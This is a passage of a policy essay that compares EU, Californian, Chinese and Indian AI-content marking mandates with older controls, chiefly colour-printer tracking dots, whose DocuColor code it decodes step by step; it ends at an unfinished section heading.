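# Printer Tracking Dots, Cryptography Export Controls and Copy Protection as Precedents for Mandatory AI Provenance

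## What provenance mandates are and how older controls can bear on them

Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how it has changed. A provenance mandate is a law that requires AI providers, online platforms or device makers to attach, preserve or show this information. Since August 2026 the European Union and California have required many AI providers to mark what their systems generate. A company can comply most easily when it runs the model on its own servers and can add a mark before the output reaches the user. But some capable models are files that anyone can download, alter and run without the developer's help. Can a law make AI output traceable when such models are available?

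The mandates are too new to have produced much evidence of their own, but older controls have a longer record. Manufacturers built colour laser printers to print tiny dots that identify the machine. The United States government restricted the export of strong cryptography. Publishers of music, films and software put digital locks on their products (digital rights management, or DRM).

### Watermarks and signed metadata

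A mark is any machine-readable sign of origin in or on a piece of content. Policy texts tend to call all marks "watermarks", which causes confusion. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 policy texts from the United States and the EU, 43 of them bills or laws. Some of the texts used the word only for invisible patterns, some for patterns and metadata together, and some for every method of tracing content. Two kinds of mark need separate names because they fail in different ways.

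A watermark is a pattern embedded in the content itself. An encoder slightly changes the pixels of an image or the sound of a recording, or steers a language model's choice of words, and a matching detector later looks for the pattern. The pattern usually holds provenance information or a reference number for looking it up, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026). Designers have to trade off how much processing the mark survives, how little it disturbs the content, and how many bits it carries, as RAND's *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (2024) explains. Text leaves the least room for a watermark, and Young and colleagues note that paraphrasing defeats text watermarks and that detectors do worse on short passages.

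Signed metadata is a record attached to the file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a collaboration of more than 300 organisations, institutions and individuals. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, sets out the procedure:

1. The camera or program that produces the file writes a set of assertions, which are statements such as "created" or "edited", with details of the tool.
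2. One compulsory assertion, the hard binding, contains a cryptographic hash: a short value computed from the file's data, which comes out differently if anyone alters the data.
3. The program lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a secret key.
4. Assertions, claim and signature together make up a manifest, which the program normally embeds in the file.
5. Checking software recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest, and verifies the signature.

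The last step relies on the type of certificate that browsers use to verify websites and on C2PA's list of trusted certificate issuers. A valid result means that a recognised signer vouched for the statements and that nobody has altered the file since. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that it does not mean the statements are true.

Signed metadata is easily lost. Social media sites resize and recompress pictures, and C2PA acknowledges that this routinely removes or corrupts the manifest. Its optional remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository and put a watermark in the picture that leads back to the copy. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* accepts the criticism that neither kind of mark may be sufficient alone. C2PA also designed its standard for voluntary use by people who want others to know where their work came from, whereas a mandate also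 applies it to people who may want to hide that information.

### Labels, identifiers and detectors

Most AI marks identify a tool. Young and colleagues report that the hidden mark California requires holds details such as the provider's name, the system version and the creation date. A C2PA signature likewise belongs to the software or hardware vendor. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension to the standard, lets the creator add a person's identity. Printer dots are more specific because they encode the serial number of one machine, which can usually be traced to one office or household.

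That boundary depends more on policy than on engineering. A watermark with room for a reference number could carry a new number for every output, and a provider that kept records could match each number to an account. The same technique can therefore serve as a label or a tracking device, depending on what the provider records and who may request those records.

Marking also differs from after-the-fact detection, in which software examines content for traces that the generator left unintentionally. *FARE* (2026), a paper on identifying image generators, points out that watermarking assumes a cooperative provider, while forensic methods use by-products of generation. A provider who controls the watermark can even put it on pictures from another generator. Young and colleagues estimate that detection is about 95 per cent accurate when the generator is known and nobody has tried to fool the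 detector, but cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors fell below 70 per cent precision on hard material. They still regard detectors as the main defence against hostile use of open-source models, because they expect malicious content from those models to carry no marks.

A missing mark is weak evidence. RAND points out that it shows only that the item is not unaltered AI output, and only if every generator adds marks.

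### Open-weight models and how good they are

A trained model consists mainly of weights, the numerical parameters that encode what it learned. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, stresses that a vendor permanently gives up control by releasing the weights, because people can copy the file, run it on their own machines and keep it forever.

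This undermines both kinds of mark. A developer can put a watermark in the code that turns the model's calculations into output, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that users can disable that code. The developer can instead build the watermark into the weights, although the same paper cites evaluations in which ordinary modifications, including further training and compression, made it undetectable. Signed metadata needs a secret key, and the owner of a personal computer has administrator control over every program that might use one. Young and colleagues expect signing on such machines to produce AI content with no manifest and real content with a manifest labelling it synthetic.

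Honest users can still leave a default mark in place. How much dishonest users matter depends partly on what downloadable models can do.

Open-weight text models are close behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average lag in the first months of 2026 at four months.

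The lag of open models behind closed ones depends on the test and changes quickly. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on another index, three points below the best closed model. By 4 December, after newer closed releases, the gap was 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

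Fakes are more often pictures, and closed image models still lead open ones. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks models by blind votes between pairs of images. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 ranked first, followed by other closed models. Around the middle of that year, the best closed model scored 1339 points and the best open-weight model 1230. On the usual Elo scale, a rating method borrowed from chess, a difference of 109 points means that voters would choose the closed model's picture about 65 times in 100.

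Open image models are also small. The best-ranked one in late November, Ant Group's Ming-Image-0.2-Design, has 6 billion parameters (Faisal, 2026, *Ant Group Open-Sources Ming-Image-0.2-Design*). Alibaba's Qwen Image 2.1 has 7 billion and produces a picture in under 30 seconds on a home graphics card, according to Martindale (2026, *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*). Nvidia published a larger generator in November. By the company's own figures, the full system around it beat GPT Image 2 on several tests and trailed on two, the Chinese news site Phoenix reported (凤凰网科技, 2026, *英伟达开放新生图模型权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2*). OpenAI had by then replaced GPT Image 2 with a better model.

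In video the gap may be narrower still. At least one open-weight model was in the top three by blind votes in November, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). Later that month MAGI-2, from the Chinese start-up Sand.ai, took first place in the image-to-video ranking. The company had promised to publish the weights but had not yet done so, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026).

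For a mandate, a model's size may matter more than how far it lags behind the best models. A model some months behind can often produce a picture convincing enough to deceive people. If it fits on a home computer, people can use it without going through a company. MAGI-2 has 480 billion parameters, and few people own the hardware to run it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, exceeded even Moonshot's own computing capacity. Most users of very large open models will therefore go through a company that runs the model for them, and a law can regulate that company.

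### Three kinds of control, and what history can show

The older controls had different aims. Printer makers wanted to trace pages back to the machine that printed them, without restricting what people could print. The American government wanted to restrict the distribution of strong cryptography to keep it from certain foreign users. Film, music and software companies wanted to limit what customers could do with files even after they had both the file and the player.

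AI provenance mandates share features with all three older controls. A watermark that a provider adds to every image works like the printer dots. A rule that forbids hosting platforms (websites that offer weights or source code for download) to carry generators without marks restricts distribution, as export controls did, and is hard to enforce for the same reason, since files cross borders easily. A mark that must survive on a computer controlled by someone who wants to remove it faces the same problem as copy protection. The precedents therefore need to be judged separately, because a mandate might succeed where it resembles the printer dots and fail where it resembles copy protection.

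An analogy can be right about one part of a technology and wrong about another, so each part has to be compared separately. Sharma shows this with a different precedent. American politicians treat Chinese open-weight models as a repeat of Huawei, the Chinese company whose telecoms equipment Congress paid to remove from rural networks. Sharma argues that the comparison fails for the weight file itself, because nobody can embargo or remove weights the way they can equipment. But she thinks it holds almost exactly for the financing, cloud services and training programmes around the file.

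Past cases can show how a control operated, who had reason to maintain or defeat it, and how it affected people it was not aimed at. These findings carry over when the incentives are similar, but rates do not. The share of colour printers that print dots does not predict the share of AI images that will carry a readable watermark, because printers are physical products made in factories, while model weights are files that can be copied repeatedly. The three cases are also not a representative sample. People remember these controls partly because they led to public fights, and a control that succeeded quietly would be easier to overlook.

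### Five questions for every case

The same questions can go to each of the older controls and to AI marks.

1. How many parties must comply? A control is cheap to enforce at a chokepoint, a small group of firms through which a technology must pass. As of September 2025 Fábrega and colleagues knew of only three companies that had deployed invisible watermarks: Google, Meta and Amazon. A regulator can write to three companies, or to thirty. Open weights add everyone who downloads the file.

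2. Can one break serve everyone? Some kinds of circumvention (removing, avoiding or forging a mark) take fresh effort for every item. Others need one skilled person, who then publishes a tool or an altered copy of the model that the unskilled can use. The average user's ability matters in the first situation and hardly at all in the second.

3. Who gains from keeping the control? A photographer who signs her pictures has a reason to protect the signature. An AI provider may lose customers by marking. OpenAI developed a text watermark and decided against using it, citing false alarms, stigma for non-native speakers and easy removal. Fábrega and colleagues also mention a survey in which 30 per cent of users said that they would leave ChatGPT if it watermarked its output.

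4. How much coverage does the purpose need? An investigator who wants a lead can benefit from a mark that appears in a minority of cases. A public that wants to treat unmarked pictures as real needs nearly all AI pictures to carry one. Suppose that half the pictures on a website come from AI and that 90 per cent of those have a readable mark. An unmarked picture then still has a 9 per cent chance of being AI-made. If only half have a mark, the chance is 33 per cent, and the people who set out to deceive will be over-represented among the unmarked.

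5. What harm does it do to others? Marks can expose people who had good reason to stay anonymous. They can also cast doubt on honest work that lacks them. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, in which someone manipulates the signals so that an authentic photograph appears synthetic, or a synthetic one authentic. The more faith the public has in marks, the more such a forgery is worth.

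## The laws in force and how they reach downloadable models

The European Union and California both place the main duty to mark AI output on whoever supplies the generator to the public. They differ on whether a file of weights legally counts as a generator, and on whether a website that offers the file for download has any duties. These two differences largely determine what the law can do about open-weight models.

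### The EU's marking rule

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. Their technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, and they may take costs and the state of the art into account.

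The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), approved on 20 July, explain these terms. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In the guidelines, robustness means that detection still works after common alterations and deliberate attacks. But a provider need not use a technique that nobody has yet developed or brought to market, and experimental research does not count as the state of the art. If no available watermark survives an attacker who holds the weights, a provider can argue that the Act does not require one that does.

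Marking is only half of the duty. A provider that marks its output but offers no way to detect the marks breaks the rule.

The Act exempts systems when they help with standard editing or leave the substance of the input unchanged. It also exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. In the European Commission's examples, translating a text, correcting colours and blurring faces need no mark, but summarising a text, replacing a face or deleting a person from a photograph in a way that changes its meaning needs one. The Commission's guidelines also exempt strictly technical output that stays inside a company. They may exempt scenes that a video game generates and immediately discards, if marking is not feasible and the player knows that AI made them.

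Commentators have disagreed about whether Article 50(2) covers source code written by an AI system. The non-binding guidelines exclude such code, along with configuration files, database queries and any comments that form an integral part of the code. The European Commission reasons that the rule exists to protect people from deception, whereas computers execute code. The exemption applies to a system's output, so an image generator distributed as source code is still subject to the rule.

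The duty began on 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus gave systems already on the market by then until 2 December to comply, and that grace period is now over. Providers do not have to mark older output. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rule, except that the Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model.

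### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 50(2) does not prescribe a technique, but the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a provider can do to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission has accepted it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance and reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Authorities will check signatories mainly against the Code. A company that does not sign has to show that its own method is adequate and should expect more questions.

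Signatories mark images, audio, video and text inside a document file with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The Code does not name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, observes that only C2PA fits the Code's description. Logs or fingerprints of past outputs can supplement these marks but cannot replace them.

Plain text can't carry metadata, so providers need only watermark it, and only when a passage is longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 150 English words. Fake product reviews and social media posts are often shorter. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that text watermarks are less reliable than other watermarks, and they allow providers to restrict the text detector to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and police.

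Detection is free, except that a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who send very large numbers of requests. Each company's watermark needs its own detector, so someone who has a picture but doesn't know which generator made it won't know which detector to use. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that signatories must address this by making their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. They can use a common interface, a public signpost in the content that points to the right detector, a shared detector, or something comparable.

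It is still undecided how robust the marks must be in practice. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that there are no common benchmarks yet, so providers start with their own tests. An authority can review those tests, but it has no agreed score to compare the results with.

The European Commission also says the EU's marking duty concerns how content was made, not who made it, and tells providers not to process information about the creator for this purpose. A provider that put an account number in its watermark would have to justify that under data protection law.

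### Open systems and open models in the EU

The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software, but the exemption does not cover Article 50. A company that offers an open-source image generator as a working system must mark its output like any other provider.

The duty applies to systems, however, and a model's weights alone are not a system. They become part of one when someone combines them with a program that takes a request and returns a picture. Under the guidelines, providers of free and open-source components, including models, have no duty under Article 50 unless the component is itself a system. The European Commission does encourage them to build in marking where that is proportionate and feasible.

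Earlier drafts of the Code called for model providers to build marking into the model itself, so that every company building on it would inherit the mark, according to CADE's *EU publishes first draft Code of Practice on transparency for AI-generated content*. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, reviewed the second draft and listed open-weight models among four areas where the Code needed strengthening. The final text only encourages model providers to add watermarks, and Bontcheva and colleagues define "encouraged" as purely voluntary. A small firm that builds an app on an unmarked open model therefore has to find and add a watermark itself.

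Two other measures in the Code make exceptions for software that runs on the user's own machine or has an open licence. Signatories must keep their signing keys secret unless the setting does not permit it, and Bontcheva and colleagues give local deployment as the example. This exception is realistic, but it removes much of the signature's value.

The other measure normally requires signatories to forbid users, in their terms or documentation, to remove or tamper with metadata. Signatories who use a free and open-source licence need only tell users that leaving metadata intact is good practice, because such a licence lets people change the software. Even the stricter version mentions only metadata, not watermarks. The Code by Bontcheva and colleagues does, however, require signatories to promise not to offer or advertise tools whose purpose is to circumvent marks of any kind. That promise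 binds only signatories, and Article 50 does not ban removing marks.

### California's law after SB 1000

California wrote its AI transparency law in three stages. The *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) applied to providers whose systems had more than a million monthly users. *Assembly Bill No. 853* (AB 853, 2025) postponed the start from January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for online platforms, hosting platforms and makers of cameras and recorders. SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect, and rewrote the providers' duties eight weeks after they had begun.

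The text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026) removes the user threshold. A covered provider is now anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative system that is publicly accessible in California, including a hobbyist with forty users. Two narrow exemptions remain, for video games without user-generated content and, until 2029, for systems designed mainly as assistive technology for disabled people.

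California's law requires covered providers to put a hidden mark, called a latent disclosure, in images, video and audio. It doesn't require one in text, so a long chatbot answer falls under the EU rule but not California's. The mark must include the provider, system, date and a unique identifier, and indicate whether the system created or altered the content. It must also be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", though here too only as far as is technically feasible. Cropping, resizing and similar minor changes do not trigger the duty.

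Providers must also offer a free tool for reading the mark, or direct users to someone else's. The tool may not show personal information found in the content unless that person has expressly agreed. This rule limits what outsiders can learn from the unique identifier, but it doesn't limit what the provider can look up.

SB 1000 also dropped the earlier duty to offer users a visible label. The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels lead people to assume that everything unlabelled is authentic. In the same statement, reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), he conceded that some marking methods do not yet withstand attacks, or even file compression. The state still requires marks that are very hard to remove, but the words "technically feasible" limit that requirement to what current methods can achieve.

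The most relevant change for open weights concerns licensed copies. SB 942 obliged a provider to revoke the licence of anyone who disabled the marking. That was an odd fit for open models, since many open licences are irrevocable. As the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains, SB 1000 substitutes a procedure of notice and reporting:

1. The provider tells each licensee, when it grants the licence, what the law requires of them.
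2. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours either to end the licence or to notify the licensee.
3. A licensee who receives the notice has 96 hours to restore compliance or to stop using and offering the system, including any copies, and to report which of these they did.
4. If no report arrives, or the licensee reports having done neither, the provider informs the Attorney General.

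The provider has no duty to look for altered copies. Someone who downloads a model under a pseudonym can hardly be identified as a licensee, so the procedure will mostly affect companies that build products on a model and give their names.

Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and for providers, large online platforms and device makers, each day counts as a separate violation. AB 853 had also let officials ask a court to order a non-compliant licensee to stop. SB 1000 omits that clause, leaving the general penalty.

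### The duty on hosting platforms

From 1 January 2027, California will prohibit hosting platforms from knowingly making available a generative AI system that does not place the state's required disclosures in its output. The rule applies to platforms of any size, even if the download is free. Article 50 of the EU AI Act has no equivalent provision.

SB 1000 amends the definitions, the rules for providers, the penalties and the exemptions. It leaves the hosting rule in section 22757.3.2 unchanged but widens it indirectly, because that rule refers to the disclosures that covered providers owe. While the million-user threshold stood, a platform could argue that a small developer owed no disclosures and that its model was therefore lawful to carry. That argument has largely gone, because the providers of almost every public image, video and audio generator now owe them. The law leaves some doubt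 about text generators, which fall within the definition of a generative system although no disclosure applies to text. The sensible reading is that platforms may carry them as before.

Much depends on the word "knowingly", which the California Legislature did not define. The section contains no complaint procedure and no duty to inspect uploads. A platform that doesn't test uploads will know little about them, at least until someone sends it a report.

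The section may also cover less than it first appears to. An image generator that comes with working marking code places disclosures when the platform offers it, even if a user can delete that code within minutes. The platform could be at fault only if the marking fell short of the "extraordinarily difficult to remove" standard, which again applies only as far as is feasible. The duty therefore applies most clearly to generators published without any marking and to copies from which someone has already removed it. The financial threat is also modest, because the law does not list hosting platforms among the parties for whom each day is a new violation. It is also unclear whether a platform that carries ten such models commits one violation or ten.

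Separate duties take effect on the same date for large online platforms, meaning social networks, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users. They must detect standard provenance data in what people post, show it to users and, where feasible, avoid knowingly stripping it. The European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks. Ordinary users can remove a mark from a picture without breaking the California law. Cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from 2028 will have to embed a mark in genuine recordings by default.

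### Bans on removal in China and India

China has the broadest ban on removal. Its labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require online services to put visible labels on AI content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. They bar anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or concealing these labels, or supplying tools or services for doing so. Social media platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and warn viewers when they find one or suspect that content is synthetic.

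A user in China may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then log who received it and keep the log for at least six months, so labelling becomes a way of tracing people. The duty to label falls on companies that run services, so it is unclear whether it applies to a person who generates pictures at home with a downloaded model. It is also unclear whether the ban on removing labels covers a generator that never adds one, since there is nothing to remove.

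India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. An intermediary that offers a tool for making synthetic content must label the results prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. It may not enable anyone to alter, suppress or remove the label or metadata. Large social media platforms must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. The ban on removal is narrower than China's because it applies to the service rather than the user. It does little to restrict software that runs on a personal computer without any intermediary.

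### Where legislation and technology do not match

Earlier bills also had a gap between systems and models. Fábrega and colleagues searched legislative databases and official websites for documents published between January 2022 and 3 January 2025, using terms such as "watermark", "provenance" and "deepfakes". They kept 43 legislative documents, of which 36 were rejected bills and 7 had become law. Two researchers sorted passages from these and six other policy documents into 56 categories, such as who must add a mark, who checks it, and whom the checker has to trust. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

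Fábrega and colleagues found that the drafters not only used the word "watermark" loosely but often lacked the concepts that engineers work with. Six bills regulated AI without defining it. Others defined AI as software that creates new content, which describes only generative AI. Only a few documents explicitly discussed generative models, and some of those mentioned models without defining them. A legislature that does not distinguish a model from the service built around it can hardly decide which of the two should carry a mark, or what happens when someone downloads the model and runs it without the service.

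Some bills applied only to deceptive media. H 5450, for example, covered recordings that a reasonable person would believe show someone doing something they never did. A judge may be able to apply that test to a finished video, but a generator adds its watermark when it creates the output. At that point the provider cannot know, and the software cannot detect, whether someone will pass the result off as real. A duty to mark that exempted harmless output would therefore miss much of the output that is later used to deceive.

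The newer laws avoid several of these faults. The EU and California require marking whether or not the content is deceptive, and both require a means of detection and compatibility between different companies' marks. Fábrega and colleagues had suggested that policy might have to push companies towards common standards. Their corpus ends before AB 853, SB 1000 and the Code of Practice, and is mostly American bills that failed, so it is better evidence of how legislators thought about marks than of what the law now requires.

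### Who owes what when someone strips a model

Suppose a company publishes an image generator as a file of weights, with a program that runs the model and marks each picture. A stranger downloads both, deletes the marking code and posts the result on a hosting platform under a new name. Other people then use this copy to make pictures.

| Party | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Must mark, because it supplied a working system; would owe nothing for bare weights | Must mark; must act within 72 hours if it knows that an identifiable licensee disabled the marking |
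| Stranger | Becomes a provider with a duty to mark if the supply counts as commercial | Has 96 hours after a notice to restore the marking or stop; may also be a covered provider |
| Hosting platform | No duty under Article 50 | From 1 January 2027, may not knowingly offer the stripped copy |
| Person who makes a picture | Must label a deepfake if acting professionally | No duty |
| Social media platform | Encouragement to preserve marks | From 1 January 2027, must look for marks, but will find none here |

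In the EU, the stranger's position is the hardest to determine. In an example from the European Commission, a company that modifies another provider's system and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. A private person can also be a provider, and the Act's exclusion for personal, non-professional activity protects only those who use a system. But the Act defines supply on the market as supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A start-up that offers the stripped generator free to attract customers fits that definition, but an anonymous hobbyist may not.

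The stranger can also easily avoid the marking duty by posting only the weights, without the program. The weights alone are a component, so the duty falls on whoever next builds a system with them. The pictures are unmarked in both cases.

In California the stranger's main risk is the 96-hour deadline, which starts only when they receive a notice. They are also a covered provider, with their own marking duty from the first day, only if they are someone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative system. AB 3211, a failed California bill in the collection of Fábrega and colleagues, used nearly the same definition but also included anyone who "substantially modifies" a system. The law in force lacks those words, so a prosecutor would have to argue that deleting a few lines of someone else's program counts as producing a generative system.

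The original developer has probably complied with the law in both places. It supplied a system that marks its output, and neither law holds it responsible for changes a stranger makes without its knowledge. An authority could still object that the mark was too easy to remove, and the developer would reply that nothing better was feasible for software the user controls.

The two laws also don't reliably reach the person who uses the stripped copy to make a deceptive picture. The EU requires a visible label on deepfakes, but the European Commission says this duty doesn't cover deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. Laws on fraud, defamation or sexual images may apply, but they punish the deception or abuse rather than the missing mark.

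The hosting platform is therefore the only party in this chain that an official can easily find and that can withdraw the copy. From January, California will be able to fine the platform if it knowingly keeps the file online. To get the same result under Article 50, an EU authority must first find the stranger and then show that they count as a provider.

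## The record of printer tracking dots

Governments could make colour copies traceable more easily than the output of downloadable AI models, because they needed the cooperation of the few companies that built the machines. From the mid-1980s those companies made their colour copiers, and later their colour laser printers, print a watermark of tiny yellow dots on every page. The dots encode the machine's serial number and, on some models, the date and time of printing.

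### How the code got into the machines

Colour copiers made it much easier to forge banknotes. Peter Crean, a senior research fellow at Xerox, said in *Government Uses Color Laser Printer Technology to Track Documents* (Tuohey, 2004) that the company had developed the first code in-house about twenty years earlier. Several countries had expressed concern about letting Xerox sell its machines there, and the company developed the dots in response. Other manufacturers then adopted the practice. According to FindLaw, a legal website, Canon and others had been marking pages for nearly two decades by 2005.

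Accounts differ on who first asked for the dots. Anzuoni writes in *Tracing Paper* that Japan was the first government to require traceable codes and that Fuji-Xerox, a Japanese-American joint venture, developed the yellow dots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, attributes the marking to a request from the United States Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting. These accounts can all be partly true. Xerox may have built the code to satisfy foreign governments, and the Secret Service may then have encouraged the rest of the industry to copy it. Crean said that American officials had supported the work from the start and used to visit the company's laboratories.

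No American statute ever required the dots. Anzuoni relates that, according to industry insiders, officials instead let manufacturers know that machines without traceable marks could be hard to sell in the country. He does not identify the Japanese rule, so Japan may have used a law or the same kind of pressure. For a company that sold copiers worldwide, losing a large market would have cost far more than adding some yellow toner.

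In January 1993 central bankers and banknote printers from the G-10, a group of large industrial economies, set up a committee called Special Study Group 2 to assess the threat from new copying technology. A 1995 memo describes a system for tracing a counterfeit note to a particular copier and proposes studying whether the same technology could work for scanners and computers. In 1998 the group reported that manufacturers would keep identifying specific copiers for free.

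In an older case, from 1971, activists burgled an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies of the files to newspapers. Xerox helped the FBI establish that the copies came from a Xerox 660 and supplied a list of customers who leased that model, but then refused to cooperate further. The FBI put more than 200 agents on the case and never prosecuted anyone for the burglary. It knew only the copier's model, which left it with a long list of offices. A serial number would have identified the machine.

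### Disclosure and decoding

Customers learned of the dots about twenty years after the first machines began printing them. In October 2004 the Dutch journalist Wilbert de Vries reported that railway police in the Netherlands were using hidden printer codes to investigate a gang that forged train tickets. A month later Tuohey reported that Xerox and the Secret Service had confirmed the practice on the record. Crean compared the code to a licence plate. Neither he nor the Secret Service's counterfeiting specialist, Lorelei Pagano, could estimate how many machines carried it, though both said the practice was common among large manufacturers.

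To read the code, EFF staff then took eight test sheets to print shops in San Francisco and examined the results, first with a microscope and later with only a magnifying glass and a blue torch. Yellow dots on white paper look black under blue light. According to the patent *Method and apparatus for detecting photocopier tracking signatures*, the manufacturers chose yellow because most people see it less well than other colours.

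The team could soon transcribe the dots from Xerox machines but could not interpret them, and it feared that Xerox had encrypted the values. Meanwhile, supporters were sending in test pages, ideally with the machine's serial number, and the researchers compared the patterns. They also printed the same page repeatedly on one printer. Seth Schoen, EFF's staff technologist, noticed that the right-hand part of the grid stayed the same while other parts changed in small steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*. A part that never changes probably identifies the machine, and one that advances with each page is probably a clock.

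By October 2005 the team had broken the code for one product line, the Xerox DocuColor. According to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*, Xerox had indicated that only the Secret Service could read it. But Xerox had not encrypted the code, so it stayed secret only while nobody looked closely.

### Reading a DocuColor page

The DocuColor code is a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, which the printer repeats over the whole page. EFF measured one grid at about half an inch by one inch, so a torn corner can be enough to identify the machine. Each position either has a dot, which stands for 1, or is empty, which stands for 0. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* explains how to get from the dots to a date and a serial number:

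1. Set aside the top row and the leftmost column. They contain parity dots, which the printer adds so that a reader can detect mistakes.
2. Give the other seven rows, from top to bottom, the values 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.
3. In each column, add up the values of the rows that contain a dot. The result is a number between 0 and 127.
4. Look up what that column stands for. Column 2 is the minute, column 5 the hour, column 6 the day, column 7 the month and column 8 the year.
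5. Read columns 14, 13, 12 and 11, in that order, as pairs of digits. Together they give the serial number.

EFF published a pattern from a DocuColor 12 in a San Francisco copy shop before it knew what the dots meant. In the grid below, "o" stands for a dot, and the top line numbers every second column.

```
          1     3     5     7     9    11    13    15
parity    o  .  o  o  o  .  o  o  o  .  o  .  o  .  o
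64        o  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  o  .  .  .  .  o
32        o  o  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  o  o  .  .  .  o
16        o  o  .  .  .  o  .  .  .  o  o  o  .  o  .
8         .  .  .  .  o  .  .  .  .  o  o  o  .  .  o
4         .  .  .  .  o  o  o  o  .  o  .  o  o  o  o
2         .  o  .  .  .  .  o  .  .  o  .  .  .  .  .
1         o  .  .  .  .  o  .  o  .  o  o  .  o  o  .
```

The rules turn it into these values:

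| Column | Sum of the rows with dots | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 + 16 + 2 = 50 | Minute |
| 5 | 8 + 4 = 12 | Hour |
| 6 | 16 + 4 + 1 = 21 | Day |
| 7 | 4 + 2 = 6 | Month (June) |
| 8 | 4 + 1 = 5 | Year (2005) |
| 14 | 16 + 4 + 1 = 21 | Serial number, digits 1 and 2 |
| 13 | 4 + 1 = 5 | Serial number, digits 3 and 4 (05) |
| 12 | 16 + 8 + 4 = 28 | Serial number, digits 5 and 6 |
| 11 | 32 + 16 + 8 + 1 = 57 | Serial number, digits 7 and 8 |

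The printer with serial number 21052857 printed this page at 12:50 on 21 June 2005, according to its clock. Some models have six-digit serial numbers and don't use column 14. If this is one of them, its number is 052857. Columns 3, 4 and 9 are empty apart from their parity dots. Column 15 comes to 108, a value that EFF's decoding program, *DocuColor pattern interpretation* (2005), lists as unknown.

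The parity dots make the number of dots odd in every column and in every row except the top one. If someone reading this page misses the dot in column 5 at the row worth 8, the hour comes out as 4 instead of 12. Column 5 then has two dots and that row has four. Both numbers are even, so the mistake must be where the column and row cross. The program can correct any single error of this kind.

Parity protects against a smudge or a misreading, but not against forgery. Unlike a C2PA signature, the DocuColor grid does not depend on a secret key, so anyone who knows the rules could compose a valid pattern with another machine's number. A match between a page and a printer is therefore a strong lead, but it needs support from other evidence.

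The grid also doesn't contain anyone's name, so an investigator has to take the serial number to the manufacturer or distributor, who may have a record of the buyer. Tuohey reports that Xerox kept a customer database and shared the information with the government. If someone bought the printer second-hand, or if many people in an office use it, the records identify only the first buyer or the office. Even without customer records, the code can link documents to each other. Schoen said he could tell from two pages whether they came from the same printer and which was printed first.

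### The Dresden study

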